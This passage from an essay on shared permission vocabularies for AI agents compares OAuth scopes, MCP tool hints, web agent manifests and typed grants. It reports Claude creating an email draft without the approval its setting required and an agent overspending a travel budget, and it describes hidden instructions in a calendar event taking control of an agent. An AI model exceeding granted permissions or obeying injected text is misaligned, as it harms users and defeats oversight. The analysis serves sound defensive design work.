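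ONC's rules are mainly about making records accessible, and some of them make tighter control harder. Record systems must issue refresh tokens that last at least three months to many apps, although patients must be able to refuse this continuing access. Registering an app does not count as vetting it, and hospitals that vet apps themselves must not break the rules against blocking access to information. According to HL7's guide, patients often select every scope if the screen has a "select all" option.

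The certified interface is read-only. *New Horizons for Consumer-Mediated Health Information Exchange* notes that patient apps can mostly read records but not change them, apart from low-risk actions such as scheduling. ONC's October 2026 rule cut 14 certification requirements and revised seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). In the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it will concentrate on FHIR and move beyond reading.

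### Fixed wording for Australian bank data

Australia's Consumer Data Right requires banks to share a customer's data with an accredited company when the customer agrees. It also standardizes the words the customer sees. Consumer Data Right's *Authorisation scopes* explains that the scheme groups data into clusters, each with a fixed description and a matching OAuth scope. Banking has about seven of these scopes, for data such as account details, transactions and saved payees.

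The Data Standards Body, which writes the scheme's standards, requires banks and the companies receiving data to use this wording when a customer approves, reviews or withdraws access. They may add detail but cannot substitute their own terms. A customer who learns what a cluster means at one bank can apply that knowledge at another. Neither OpenID Connect nor SMART on FHIR standardises the text on the consent screen in this way.

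The official wording still needed corrections. Data61's *Consumer Experience Standards* (2020) records that "Account balance" was added to the permissions for the basic scope in November 2019, six weeks after version 1.0.0 was published. The detailed scope includes everything in the basic one, but a customer who saw only the detailed scope's description could not tell, so the Data Standards Body now requires merged wording in such cases. Faulty text would have misled customers in the same way at every bank that used it, but the standards body could correct it for all the banks at once.

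The vocabulary began with permissions to read data. *Standards for the Future* (Bragg and Johnson, 2021) recommended security measures for a future version that would let companies start payments. A scope for transaction history cannot limit access to one purchase or one shop, but the structured requests that the United Arab Emirates requires can include such details.

### Bluesky's published permission sets

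Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, which allows a person to keep their account on a server run by Bluesky or by someone else. Developers publish definitions, called Lexicons, of the records and API calls their apps use. A Bluesky post, for example, is an `app.bsky.feed.post`. The same name appears in the permission to create one:

```
repo:app.bsky.feed.post?action=create
```

An app with this permission can create posts but not edit or delete them. The permission means the same thing on every server because it refers to the same published definition.

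AT Protocol's *Permissions* defines five types of permission: writing public records (`repo`), calling other services (`rpc`), uploading files (`blob`), managing a person's identity, and managing their account. Bluesky's developers maintain this grammar, and anyone can extend the vocabulary by publishing a Lexicon. Developers adopt the protocol's terms because their servers and apps can't work with one another without them, not because a regulator required it.

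A full-featured app may need dozens or even hundreds of permissions, too many for most people to review. Since late 2025, Lexicon designers have been able to bundle them into permission sets, which AT Protocol's *Scope Builder* now recommends. The app requests the set by name, and the server fetches its definition and shows the user its title and description. This is an abridged version of the protocol's own example:

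```json
{
  "id": "com.example.authBasicFeatures",
  "type": "permission-set",
  "title": "Basic App Functionality",
  "detail": "Creation of posts and interactions",
  "permissions": [
    { "resource": "repo", "collection": ["app.example.post"] },
    { "resource": "repo", "collection": ["app.example.like"],
      "action": ["delete"] }
  ]
}
```

The description does not match the permissions. The first entry specifies no action, so the app can also change and delete posts. The second lets the app delete likes but not create them. This is only a sample, but it shows how easily a readable summary can hide or misstate what an app may do. According to AT Protocol's *Permission Requests*, the wording is up to app developers and Lexicon designers.

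The protocol does limit what a misleading set can contain. A set can only include records and calls from its own branch of the naming system, so a game's developer could not publish a set that gives access to Bluesky posts. (The example breaks this rule too, since its own name begins with `com.example` and its records' names with `app.example`.) A server can check names automatically, but the protocol has no similar check on the description. Permissions to upload files or manage an account's email cannot go in a set, so the app has to request them separately.

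A set can also change after the user approves it. If the designer adds a new type of record, apps that hold the set can get access to those records when they next refresh their tokens, without another consent screen. This lets an app add a feature without sending all its users back to approve it, but Alice could approve "Basic App Functionality" today and the app could have different access next month. SMART's `*` raises a similar problem because it covers types of data that a hospital adds later. HL7 says the consent screen should warn patients about this, giving genetic data as an example.

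Adoption has taken time. AT Protocol's *Implementing OAuth Scopes* describes an earlier stage when Bluesky supported individual permissions but had not finished permission sets. plyr.fm's *research* (2026) reported in January that the app still requested individual permissions and was considering switching to permission sets. Older "transition" scopes can give an app access to all of a user's records. The protocol's guide discourages them, but atcute, a third-party software library, still lists them.

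Even the precise permissions can specify only types of record and kinds of action, so Alice could not limit an app to deleting one particular post or to publishing three posts a day.

### One owner for every app on a phone

Phone permissions also mean the same thing in apps from thousands of unrelated developers, but the developers did not have to agree on them because Google defines Android's permissions and Apple defines the iPhone's. An Android app requests `READ_CONTACTS` to read the phone's contacts, and the operating system blocks access without that permission.

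Android has well over a hundred permissions but asks users about only a few groups, such as location, camera and contacts. Google controls the list alone, so it can revise it much faster than a committee of competitors could. In 2015 it began moving requests from installation to the moment an app needs access. It later divided permission to read shared media files into separate permissions for images, video and audio.

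The owner's choices also determine what the vocabulary leaves out, such as the photos that any Android app could once view and edit without permission. A phone's permissions apply only to the phone. They can stop an app from reading contacts, but cannot limit what the developer does with contacts the app has already read, or what an agent does in an online bank account. Android's permission terms do not work on an iPhone either.

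### What made agreement possible?

| Vocabulary | Size | Who defines the terms | Why services use it | Example of what it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenID Connect | 4 scopes for user information | OpenID Foundation | Sign-in code works with many providers | Changing a calendar |
| SMART on FHIR in the US | 38 required scopes in a current draft | HL7, with ONC choosing the required version | Certification rules | A hospital's internal access rules |
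| Australian bank data | About 7 scopes | Data Standards Body | Law | One purchase in a transaction history |
| AT Protocol | 5 types, applied to any published record or call | Bluesky's developers for the grammar, Lexicon designers for the rest | Apps and servers need it to work together | A maximum number of posts |
| Android | Well over 100 permissions | Google | The operating system enforces it | Actions in an online account |

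One explanation for these successes is that services can agree on permissions once they agree on how to describe their data, or when someone powerful forces them to. The first part fits well because the designers could build permissions from terms that already had a shared meaning. SMART's scopes use FHIR's resource types, OpenID Connect's scopes are groups of its claims, and an AT Protocol permission uses the name of the record it covers.

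A common data format is not enough to give organisations shared permissions. Google and Microsoft both support iCalendar, a standard format for events, so a Google user can send an invitation to an Outlook user, but the two companies' calendar permissions differ. CalDAV, a standard calendar API, also exists, but nobody has made both companies build their permissions around it. SMART version 1 had a related weakness, because hospitals shared the types of data but could disagree about what `write` allowed.

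In the successful cases, services handle the same kinds of data and support the same operations, such as reading a claim, searching for observations or creating a post. This gives each permission something specific to allow. A powerful enforcer can make services adopt those operations, as ONC and Australia's government did, but OpenID Connect and the AT Protocol spread without a regulator because their users gained from compatibility. The evidence therefore suggests that shared data and operations are the basic condition, and that enforcement is one way to achieve it. But five successful cases cannot rule out other explanations, and a fair test would also need to include more failed attempts.

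Enforcement had the clearest effect on the details. Without it, providers can return different parts of `profile` and Lexicon designers can write misleading summaries, whereas Australian banks have to use the same text. But an enforcer also builds the vocabulary around its own aims. ONC wanted patients to be able to take their records elsewhere, so it standardized read access first and restricted hospitals' power to turn apps away.

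### Do general-purpose agents meet these conditions?

The services that general-purpose agents use do not all share the same data and operations. MCP gives agents a common way to call tools, but each server's developers still decide what its tools do and what their inputs mean, so there is no shared set of operations for permissions to refer to.

Agents come closer to a shared vocabulary in particular fields. ONC's October rule names MCP as a newer standard that AI products could combine with FHIR. An MCP server for health records could use SMART's scope strings for its own tools, and an agent would then request `patient/Immunization.rs` at any hospital's server. The MCP server would still need a separate token from the hospital, but both grants could use the same terms. MCP doesn't require servers to use SMART's scopes.

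AP2's ten standard limits are a similar start for payments, and card networks might eventually require merchants to support them. Such a requirement would cover what an agent spends but not what it does with Alice's email. More of the existing shared scopes are for reading data than for taking actions, which is a problem for agents whose main purpose is to act.

No single enforcer covers all these fields either. ONC has power over certified health software, and bank regulators over banks. Agent makers could refuse to list services that do not use a common vocabulary, much as phone makers control their app stores. But users can connect many agents directly to unlisted MCP servers, and a service might prefer to support a competing agent.

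Mail and calendars may be the most promising place to start a shared permission vocabulary for general-purpose agents. Their data already has common formats, and Google and Microsoft run many of the accounts people want agents to use. If the two companies agreed on what "reschedule an event" permits, other providers would have a strong reason to copy them. But each company can currently serve its own customers without such an agreement.

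## Can a portable vocabulary for agents be both expressive and understandable?

If Google and Microsoft did agree on what "reschedule an event" permits, their term would have to be portable, expressive and understandable. A permission vocabulary is portable if its terms allow the same operations at services run by different organisations. It is expressive if a grant can state the limits a task needs, such as the object, the details and the duration, in a form the service can check on every call. It is understandable if someone reading a request can correctly predict what the agent will be able to do.

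Alice's request shows why these are hard to combine. Each wording below meets two of the demands at the expense of the other:

| Permission | Meets | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Change your calendar", offered by every service | Portable, understandable | The agent can also delete meetings and invite strangers |
| "Move one event without changing its guests", defined by Google alone | Expressive, understandable | Another calendar may word it differently or not offer it |
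| A shared data format for the event, times, time zone, repeats, guests, notices and expiry | Portable, expressive | Alice has to read a technical form |

Expressiveness and understandability conflict most when the same text has to serve both Alice and the calendar. The calendar needs the event's identifier and a time zone, while Alice needs the meeting's title and the new day. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes permission frameworks for AI as relatively nascent, but agents already have a few small permission vocabularies.

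### MCP's four hints

An MCP server can attach four yes-or-no labels, called annotations, to each of its tools:

| Annotation | What it tells the client | If the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes may destroy something instead of only adding to it | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
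| `openWorldHint` | Whether it deals with outside systems or people | Yes |

The defaults describe the worst case, so a client that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as one that might delete data and contact strangers. With labels, it could run read-only tools without asking, warn the user before a destructive call, and safely retry an idempotent one after a network failure.

However, a dishonest server can annotate a file-deleting tool as read-only. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use an annotation it couldn't trust. The project compromised by calling the annotations hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Most clients trust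 any server the user has installed.

Even honest labels would not help much with Alice's task. Moving a meeting overwrites its old time, so a developer could reasonably mark `move_event` as destructive, which would give it the same four values as `delete_event`. Sending an email only adds a message, so a developer could mark `send_email` as non-destructive, although nobody can take the message back. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts sending messages as destructive in its study of MCP tools.

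Many developers don't use the labels at all. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) started 195 randomly chosen servers that run on the user's own computer and found no annotations on 58.8% of their 2,766 tools. Among the servers that offered tools, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none, so developers apparently decide once for the whole server.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports that 74.0% of 98,291 tools on remote servers had at least one label. That figure drops to 52.8% without a single publisher that supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every label. Only 12.9% of all tools had a `destructiveHint` that a client could use, because the hint has no meaning for a tool marked read-only.

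Clients also make little use of the labels they receive. Yao and colleagues traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source agent applications and libraries. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive made no difference. Some of these prompted the user before every ordinary call, and most never prompted the user at all.

Following MCP's cautious defaults would let fewer destructive tools run without approval, but it would also produce more prompts for tools that aren't destructive. Yao and colleagues examined combinations of a destructive tool and an application, and in 60.7% of them the tool could run without anyone's approval. They calculate that this would fall to 5.4% if every application asked about all tools not labelled safe. But among tools that their software had flagged as suspicious and that turned out not to be destructive, the share leading to a prompt would rise from 32.5%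 to 82.6%.

The simple term "read-only" seems to work for some people. About 17% of users turn on the read-only mode of GitHub's MCP server, according to Model Context Protocol. Read-only access is easy to understand and the server can enforce it, but it would not let an agent move a meeting.

### Rules that websites publish for agents

Agents also use ordinary websites by clicking buttons and filling in forms, where there may be no OAuth scope at all. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose that each site publish a file called `agent-permissions.json`. It resembles `robots.txt`, the file that tells search engines which pages to leave alone. A rule that lets agents press a "Post" button at most ten times an hour looks like this:

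```json
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#post",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": {
    "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 3600 }
  }
}
```

The agent's browser software can check such a rule before each click. For behaviour that isn't tied to a single button, the file has guidelines in plain language, such as one against sending direct messages to users. The agent's language model has to interpret these, so compliance is less certain.

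The verbs and modifiers are portable, since `click_element` and a limit of ten an hour mean the same on every site, but the selector `#post` refers to whatever element the site's developer gave that name. An agent can therefore obey the rule without knowing whether the button publishes a comment or places an order.

These files describe what the website's owner accepts from agents, while Alice's consent screen covers what she permits, which may be much less. An agent can ignore the files. A malicious site could also hide instructions in the guidelines, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the text as untrusted.

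*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a similar file, `agents.txt`, with separate rules for different classes of agent. The sample file lets personal agents in without signing in, requires a licence from crawlers that collect training data, and refuses malicious bots. The site is meant to enforce these rules using information that agents send about themselves. This only works if the site can verify that information, because a malicious bot is unlikely to identify itself as malicious.

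*AgentBound* (2025) comes closer to meeting all three demands. It gives each MCP server a manifest with a short English description for people and a list of permissions for software, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. The term `mcp.ac.filesystem.read`, for example, lets a server read files. If an agent tries to add a permission that isn't in the manifest, the system stops the server from running. These terms can be portable because every computer has files, a clipboard and running programs, but they don't distinguish moving a meeting from deleting it.

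### Words for people, fields for machines

A vocabulary could combine the strengths of these approaches by describing one grant at two levels. People would see a few common terms, such as view, move, delete, send and pay. Services would receive typed fields like those in RAR, OAuth's extension for structured requests. A public definition would connect the two, so that neither the agent nor the service could write its own summary. For a calendar, an invented definition might look like this:

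```
Term:       event.move, version 1
Allows:     changing the start and end of one existing event
Excludes:   changing its title, guests, place or repeats; deleting it
Must state: whether guests get a notice
Sentence:   Move "{title}" to {new start}
```

As with RAR, Alice would see two requests. The first would be:

- View your events from 7 to 11 December

Once the agent had found the meeting, she would see the second:

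- Move "Planning with Bob" to Friday 11 December at 10:00
- Send one email to Bob and Mei
- This permission ends today at 18:00

The permission to move the meeting would reach the calendar in this form:

```json
{
  "term": "event.move/1",
  "event": "event-4821",
  "newStart": "2026-12-11T10:00:00+01:00",
  "newEnd": "2026-12-11T11:00:00+01:00",
  "notifyGuests": false,
  "maxUses": 1,
  "expires": "2026-12-07T18:00:00+01:00"
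}
```

Google would then have to translate the fields into checks on its own API:

| Common term | Typed details | What Google would check |
|---|---|---|
| `event.view` | Dates from 7 to 11 December | The call only reads, and returns only events on those dates |
| `event.move` | One event, new start and end, no notice, one use | The call updates that event, alters only its start and end, and sets `sendUpdates` to `none` |
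| `message.send` | Bob's and Mei's addresses, one use | The message has no other recipients, including hidden copies |

Another calendar could map `event.move` to its own `move_event` tool. Its API could be completely different, as long as the same grant permitted the same change.

*AI Identity* (2026) notes that OAuth has no mapping between scopes and an agent's skills. A few companies use small ones internally. StackOne, which connects agents to business software, lists the effects of each action and derives MCP's hints from them by a fixed rule. If all the effects are `read` or `search`, the tool is marked read-only, and if any is `delete`, it is marked destructive. It is easy to check this rule and find its gaps. For example, an action with the effect `execute`, such as running a database query, does not count as destructive, although some queries delete data.

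The mapping may leave a limit out of the summary a person sees, but it must never leave out access. If Alice's screen omitted the 18:00 deadline, she would think the agent had more power than it did, which is harmless. If it omitted that the agent could also edit the guest list, she would approve something she didn't know about. A service must enforce every limit, so a calendar that can't enforce `maxUses` has to refuse the grant.

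Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, explain how limits get lost between systems. For example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to one person, but the credential records only that the agent may send mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. Each system checks correctly, but none enforces what the user approved. In their formal model, dropping a limit that mattered always makes the next service permit more than the user intended, and preserving every limit's meaning prevents this. They have not tested the model in a working system.

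They also argue that permissions should describe effects instead of tools. In their model, an effect consists of an action, the thing it acts on, any recipients and any amount. Sending the summary to a colleague and sending it to a stranger use the same tool but have different effects, so a service could allow one and refuse the other. If the user allows the summary to go to either of two people, though, a hidden instruction can still determine which one receives it.

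### What Alice's sentence leaves out

The short description of Alice's grant is accurate, but she could still be surprised. It doesn't mention that the first request lets the agent read everything about that week's events, including any private notes. "Send one email to Bob and Mei" limits the recipients but not the text, so the agent could tell them about Alice's medical appointment on Tuesday. The meeting might also lose its room when the agent moves it.

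Some of these gaps would be easy to close. The first request could include the words "including notes and guests", or the grant could cover only titles and times. Alice could also read the email before it goes out. But if the screen listed every possible consequence, it would become the technical form she was supposed to avoid. So the people who define a term must decide which consequences are surprising enough to include in its sentence, and test those choices with users.

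### Can people trust the short description?

A permission setting can have a name that is easy to understand but describes the agent's behavior poorly. In the spring of 2026, Claude's chat app had a setting called "Needs approval". *How Agents Ask for Permission* reports that in tests of this setting, Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, and explained that it had inferred permission from the request.

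Generating the sentence from the fields that the service actually enforces would prevent this kind of mismatch. An attacker who organised the meeting could still deceive Alice through its title. The screen should therefore mark such text as coming from someone else and show who organised the meeting, although Alice may not read it.

### Would services agree on what a term means?

Services already interpret MCP's four hints differently. Outreach's *Tool Annotations* marks all the company's tools as open-world because they reach its own servers. Sample code from Nuxt, a framework for building websites, marks tools that create, update and delete records as not open-world. Both readings are reasonable, since MCP leaves "external" open to interpretation. Databricks, which makes data software, has begun to replace some of the hints in its own tools. Its *Interface* recommends a single `effect`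 field, with values such as `write`, `update` and `destructive`, and keeps the old flags for compatibility.

More detailed definitions help, up to a point. Yao and colleagues gave two language models a coding guide and access to each tool's source code, and asked them whether the tool was destructive. The models agreed with each other on 89% of the tools. People then labelled some of the same tools. In every case where they disagreed with the models, the models had labelled an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless.

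If two services classified one tool in nine differently, people could not rely on the term "destructive". A permission such as `event.move` should be more reliable because it covers one action on one kind of object, whereas "destructive" has to fit everything from databases to chat messages. Its definition can also cover borderline cases, such as whether moving one meeting in a weekly series may move the rest. A service whose API can't separate moving from editing would have to leave out `event.move` and offer the broader "edit event", which Alice would then see on her screen.

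### When safe permissions are unsafe together

The effect of a permission also depends on what else the agent can do. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a €1,500 travel budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel simultaneously to save time. Both bookings succeed, the total is over budget, and the flight is non-refundable. Correctly enforcing a term such as "book a flight under €1,000" would not have prevented the overspending.

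Model Context Protocol points out that a label on one tool cannot reveal a security risk that depends on what else is in the session. For example, researchers combined a calendar server with a tool for running code, then hid instructions in the description of a calendar event. Neither server was malicious, but together they let whoever wrote the event control the agent.

A vocabulary can still help the agent's software detect the problem. Each term could indicate whether it adds private data, outsiders' text or a way to send information out. The software, which has a record of all the agent's grants, could then warn Alice before the agent combines all three. For the trip, the airline and the hotel would both have to reserve money from one shared budget before confirming a booking. Wei and Xiong include such reservations in their model, but permission terms alone can't keep count of them,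 so someone would have to run a system that does.

### What happens when services change?

Calendars will gain features that no current list covers. Suppose `event.move` also had to cover a video room that moves with the meeting. If the registry widened the old definition, existing grants would allow more without anyone's approval, as can happen with Bluesky's permission sets. A published term should therefore never change its meaning, and any wider version should need a new approval and a new version number, which is why `event.move/1` includes one.

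Services would then have to support old versions for some time. MCP's own development rules require at least 12 months between deprecating a feature and removing it, according to MCP Directory's *MCP 2026-07-28*. Grants would also need an end date, or a service might have to support an old definition indefinitely.

When a new action has no common term, a service could define its own and label it as non-standard on the consent screen. Common terms would then cover ordinary tasks more reliably than new ones. This is a limitation, but a list that covered every possible feature in advance would be too long for anyone to learn.

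### Alternatives to a vocabulary for users

One alternative is to have experts write the policies instead of explaining permissions to users. A company's administrator can forbid destructive tools or block outside contact in any session that has used private data. Dissanayaka notes that a service also applies its own local policy to each call, even when the token is valid. Such policies probably protect employees better than even a well-written consent screen. But administrators also need reliable terms, and companies have been asking for more MCP annotations. This approach also doesn't help Alice, who has no administrator.

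A system could instead skip advance permissions and check every action as it happens. The person or program doing the check sees the real event and the real recipients, so nobody has to predict them. If a person does the checking, though, they are constantly interrupted. *How Agents Ask for Permission* found that ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting, and found no way to approve anything in advance. An automated check avoids the interruptions but needs some record of what Alice approved. A structured grant would be a more definite record than her original sentence, so structured grants and automated checks work well together.

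The strongest alternative to a shared vocabulary is a separate one for each industry. Health care and banking already have portable permissions because their services share data formats and operations. Specialists can also define "refill a prescription" far better than a general committee could. But agents work across industries. Alice's small request involves a calendar and a mailbox, and a request to book a medical appointment and pay for it would add two more industries. If each industry used its own words for deleting, sharing and spending, she would have to learn them all.

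Each industry could sensibly define its own typed details and share with the others only the few words that people see. Banks would define the fields of a payment and hospitals would define the fields of a health record, while "view", "delete" and "pay" would keep the same broad meaning in both. This is less ambitious than a universal permission language, and one industry could start without waiting for the rest.

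### Who would maintain the registry?

Somebody has to publish the definitions, number the versions and decide whether a service uses a term correctly. The nearest body is MCP's Tool Annotations Interest Group, whose participants include Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic. These companies build both agents and the services that agents use, so they could put a shared term into practice quickly. But under its charter, the group can only make recommendations, and changes to the standard go through a separate process. The group has not yet decided whether MCP needs a few well-defined hints or a richer vocabulary.

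In March the project suggested five questions for judging any new annotation:

- What would a client do differently because of it?
- Is it useful if the server can't be trusted?
- Could a private field do the same job?
- Does it help a client reason about combinations of tools?
- Is it a hint or a contract?

The last question matters most for permissions because a hint can be useful even if some servers get it wrong, but `event.move` protects Alice only if the calendar enforces it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends putting such contracts in the authorization system or other enforced controls, not in annotations. The interest group could propose the words people see, but the typed permissions would fit better in a body that already works on authorization, such as the IETF or the OpenID Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral organisation that now oversees both MCP and A2A,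 could bring the groups together.

The largest providers will press whoever runs the registry to define terms around their existing APIs. For example, if one company's calendar can't move a meeting without notifying its guests, the company will want the definition of `event.move` to include notifying guests. The registry could resist this pressure by giving people who represent users a vote on the definitions and by publishing the reasons for each decision.

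Disputes about an existing term are easier to settle with examples than with arguments about wording. Suppose a user complains that an agent with `event.move` added a guest. The registry could turn the complaint into a test call to the service. If the service accepted the call, it would have to fix the fault or stop advertising the term. Model Context Protocol already requires tests of this kind before an addition to its standard becomes final. A registry can't force a service to comply, but the makers of popular agents could display a term that failed the test as non-standard.

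### Tests for a proposal

Researchers should test whether users understand such a vocabulary before anyone adopts it. They could show users Alice's two requests and ask whether the agent can delete the meeting, invite a stranger, write to someone other than Bob and Mei, or do anything tomorrow. The most important errors are when people think the agent can't do something it can. A second group should see today's scope descriptions for comparison. Unsafe requests should be rare and appear late in the session, since people are less careful after many harmless prompts. Each translation of the terms needs its own test.

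Independent developers should also agree on what the terms mean. To test this, several teams would build the checks separately, using only the published definitions, and run them on the same few hundred calls. These would include a change to a weekly meeting, an email with a BCC recipient and a request sent a minute after the deadline. If one team's software accepts a call that the others refuse, the definition needs work, and 89% agreement would be too low for permissions.

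When a grant passes through several services, every limit has to arrive intact, or one of the services has to refuse the grant. Testers could check this by passing Alice's permission from her agent to Bob's, then to his calendar, and comparing what the calendar accepts with what she approved. The test should also include a service that supports only an older version of the vocabulary, because an update must not widen access that people have already approved.

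Finally, the vocabulary has to fit what people ask agents to do. Researchers could collect a few weeks of real requests, with the users' consent, and count how many the common terms can express and how many permission prompts the requests would trigger. Moving one meeting is an easy case, while "handle my inbox while I'm away" needs limits that cover messages that haven't arrived yet. If agents had to fall back on `gmail.send` for most requests, Alice would see clearer wording but still grant nearly the same access as before.
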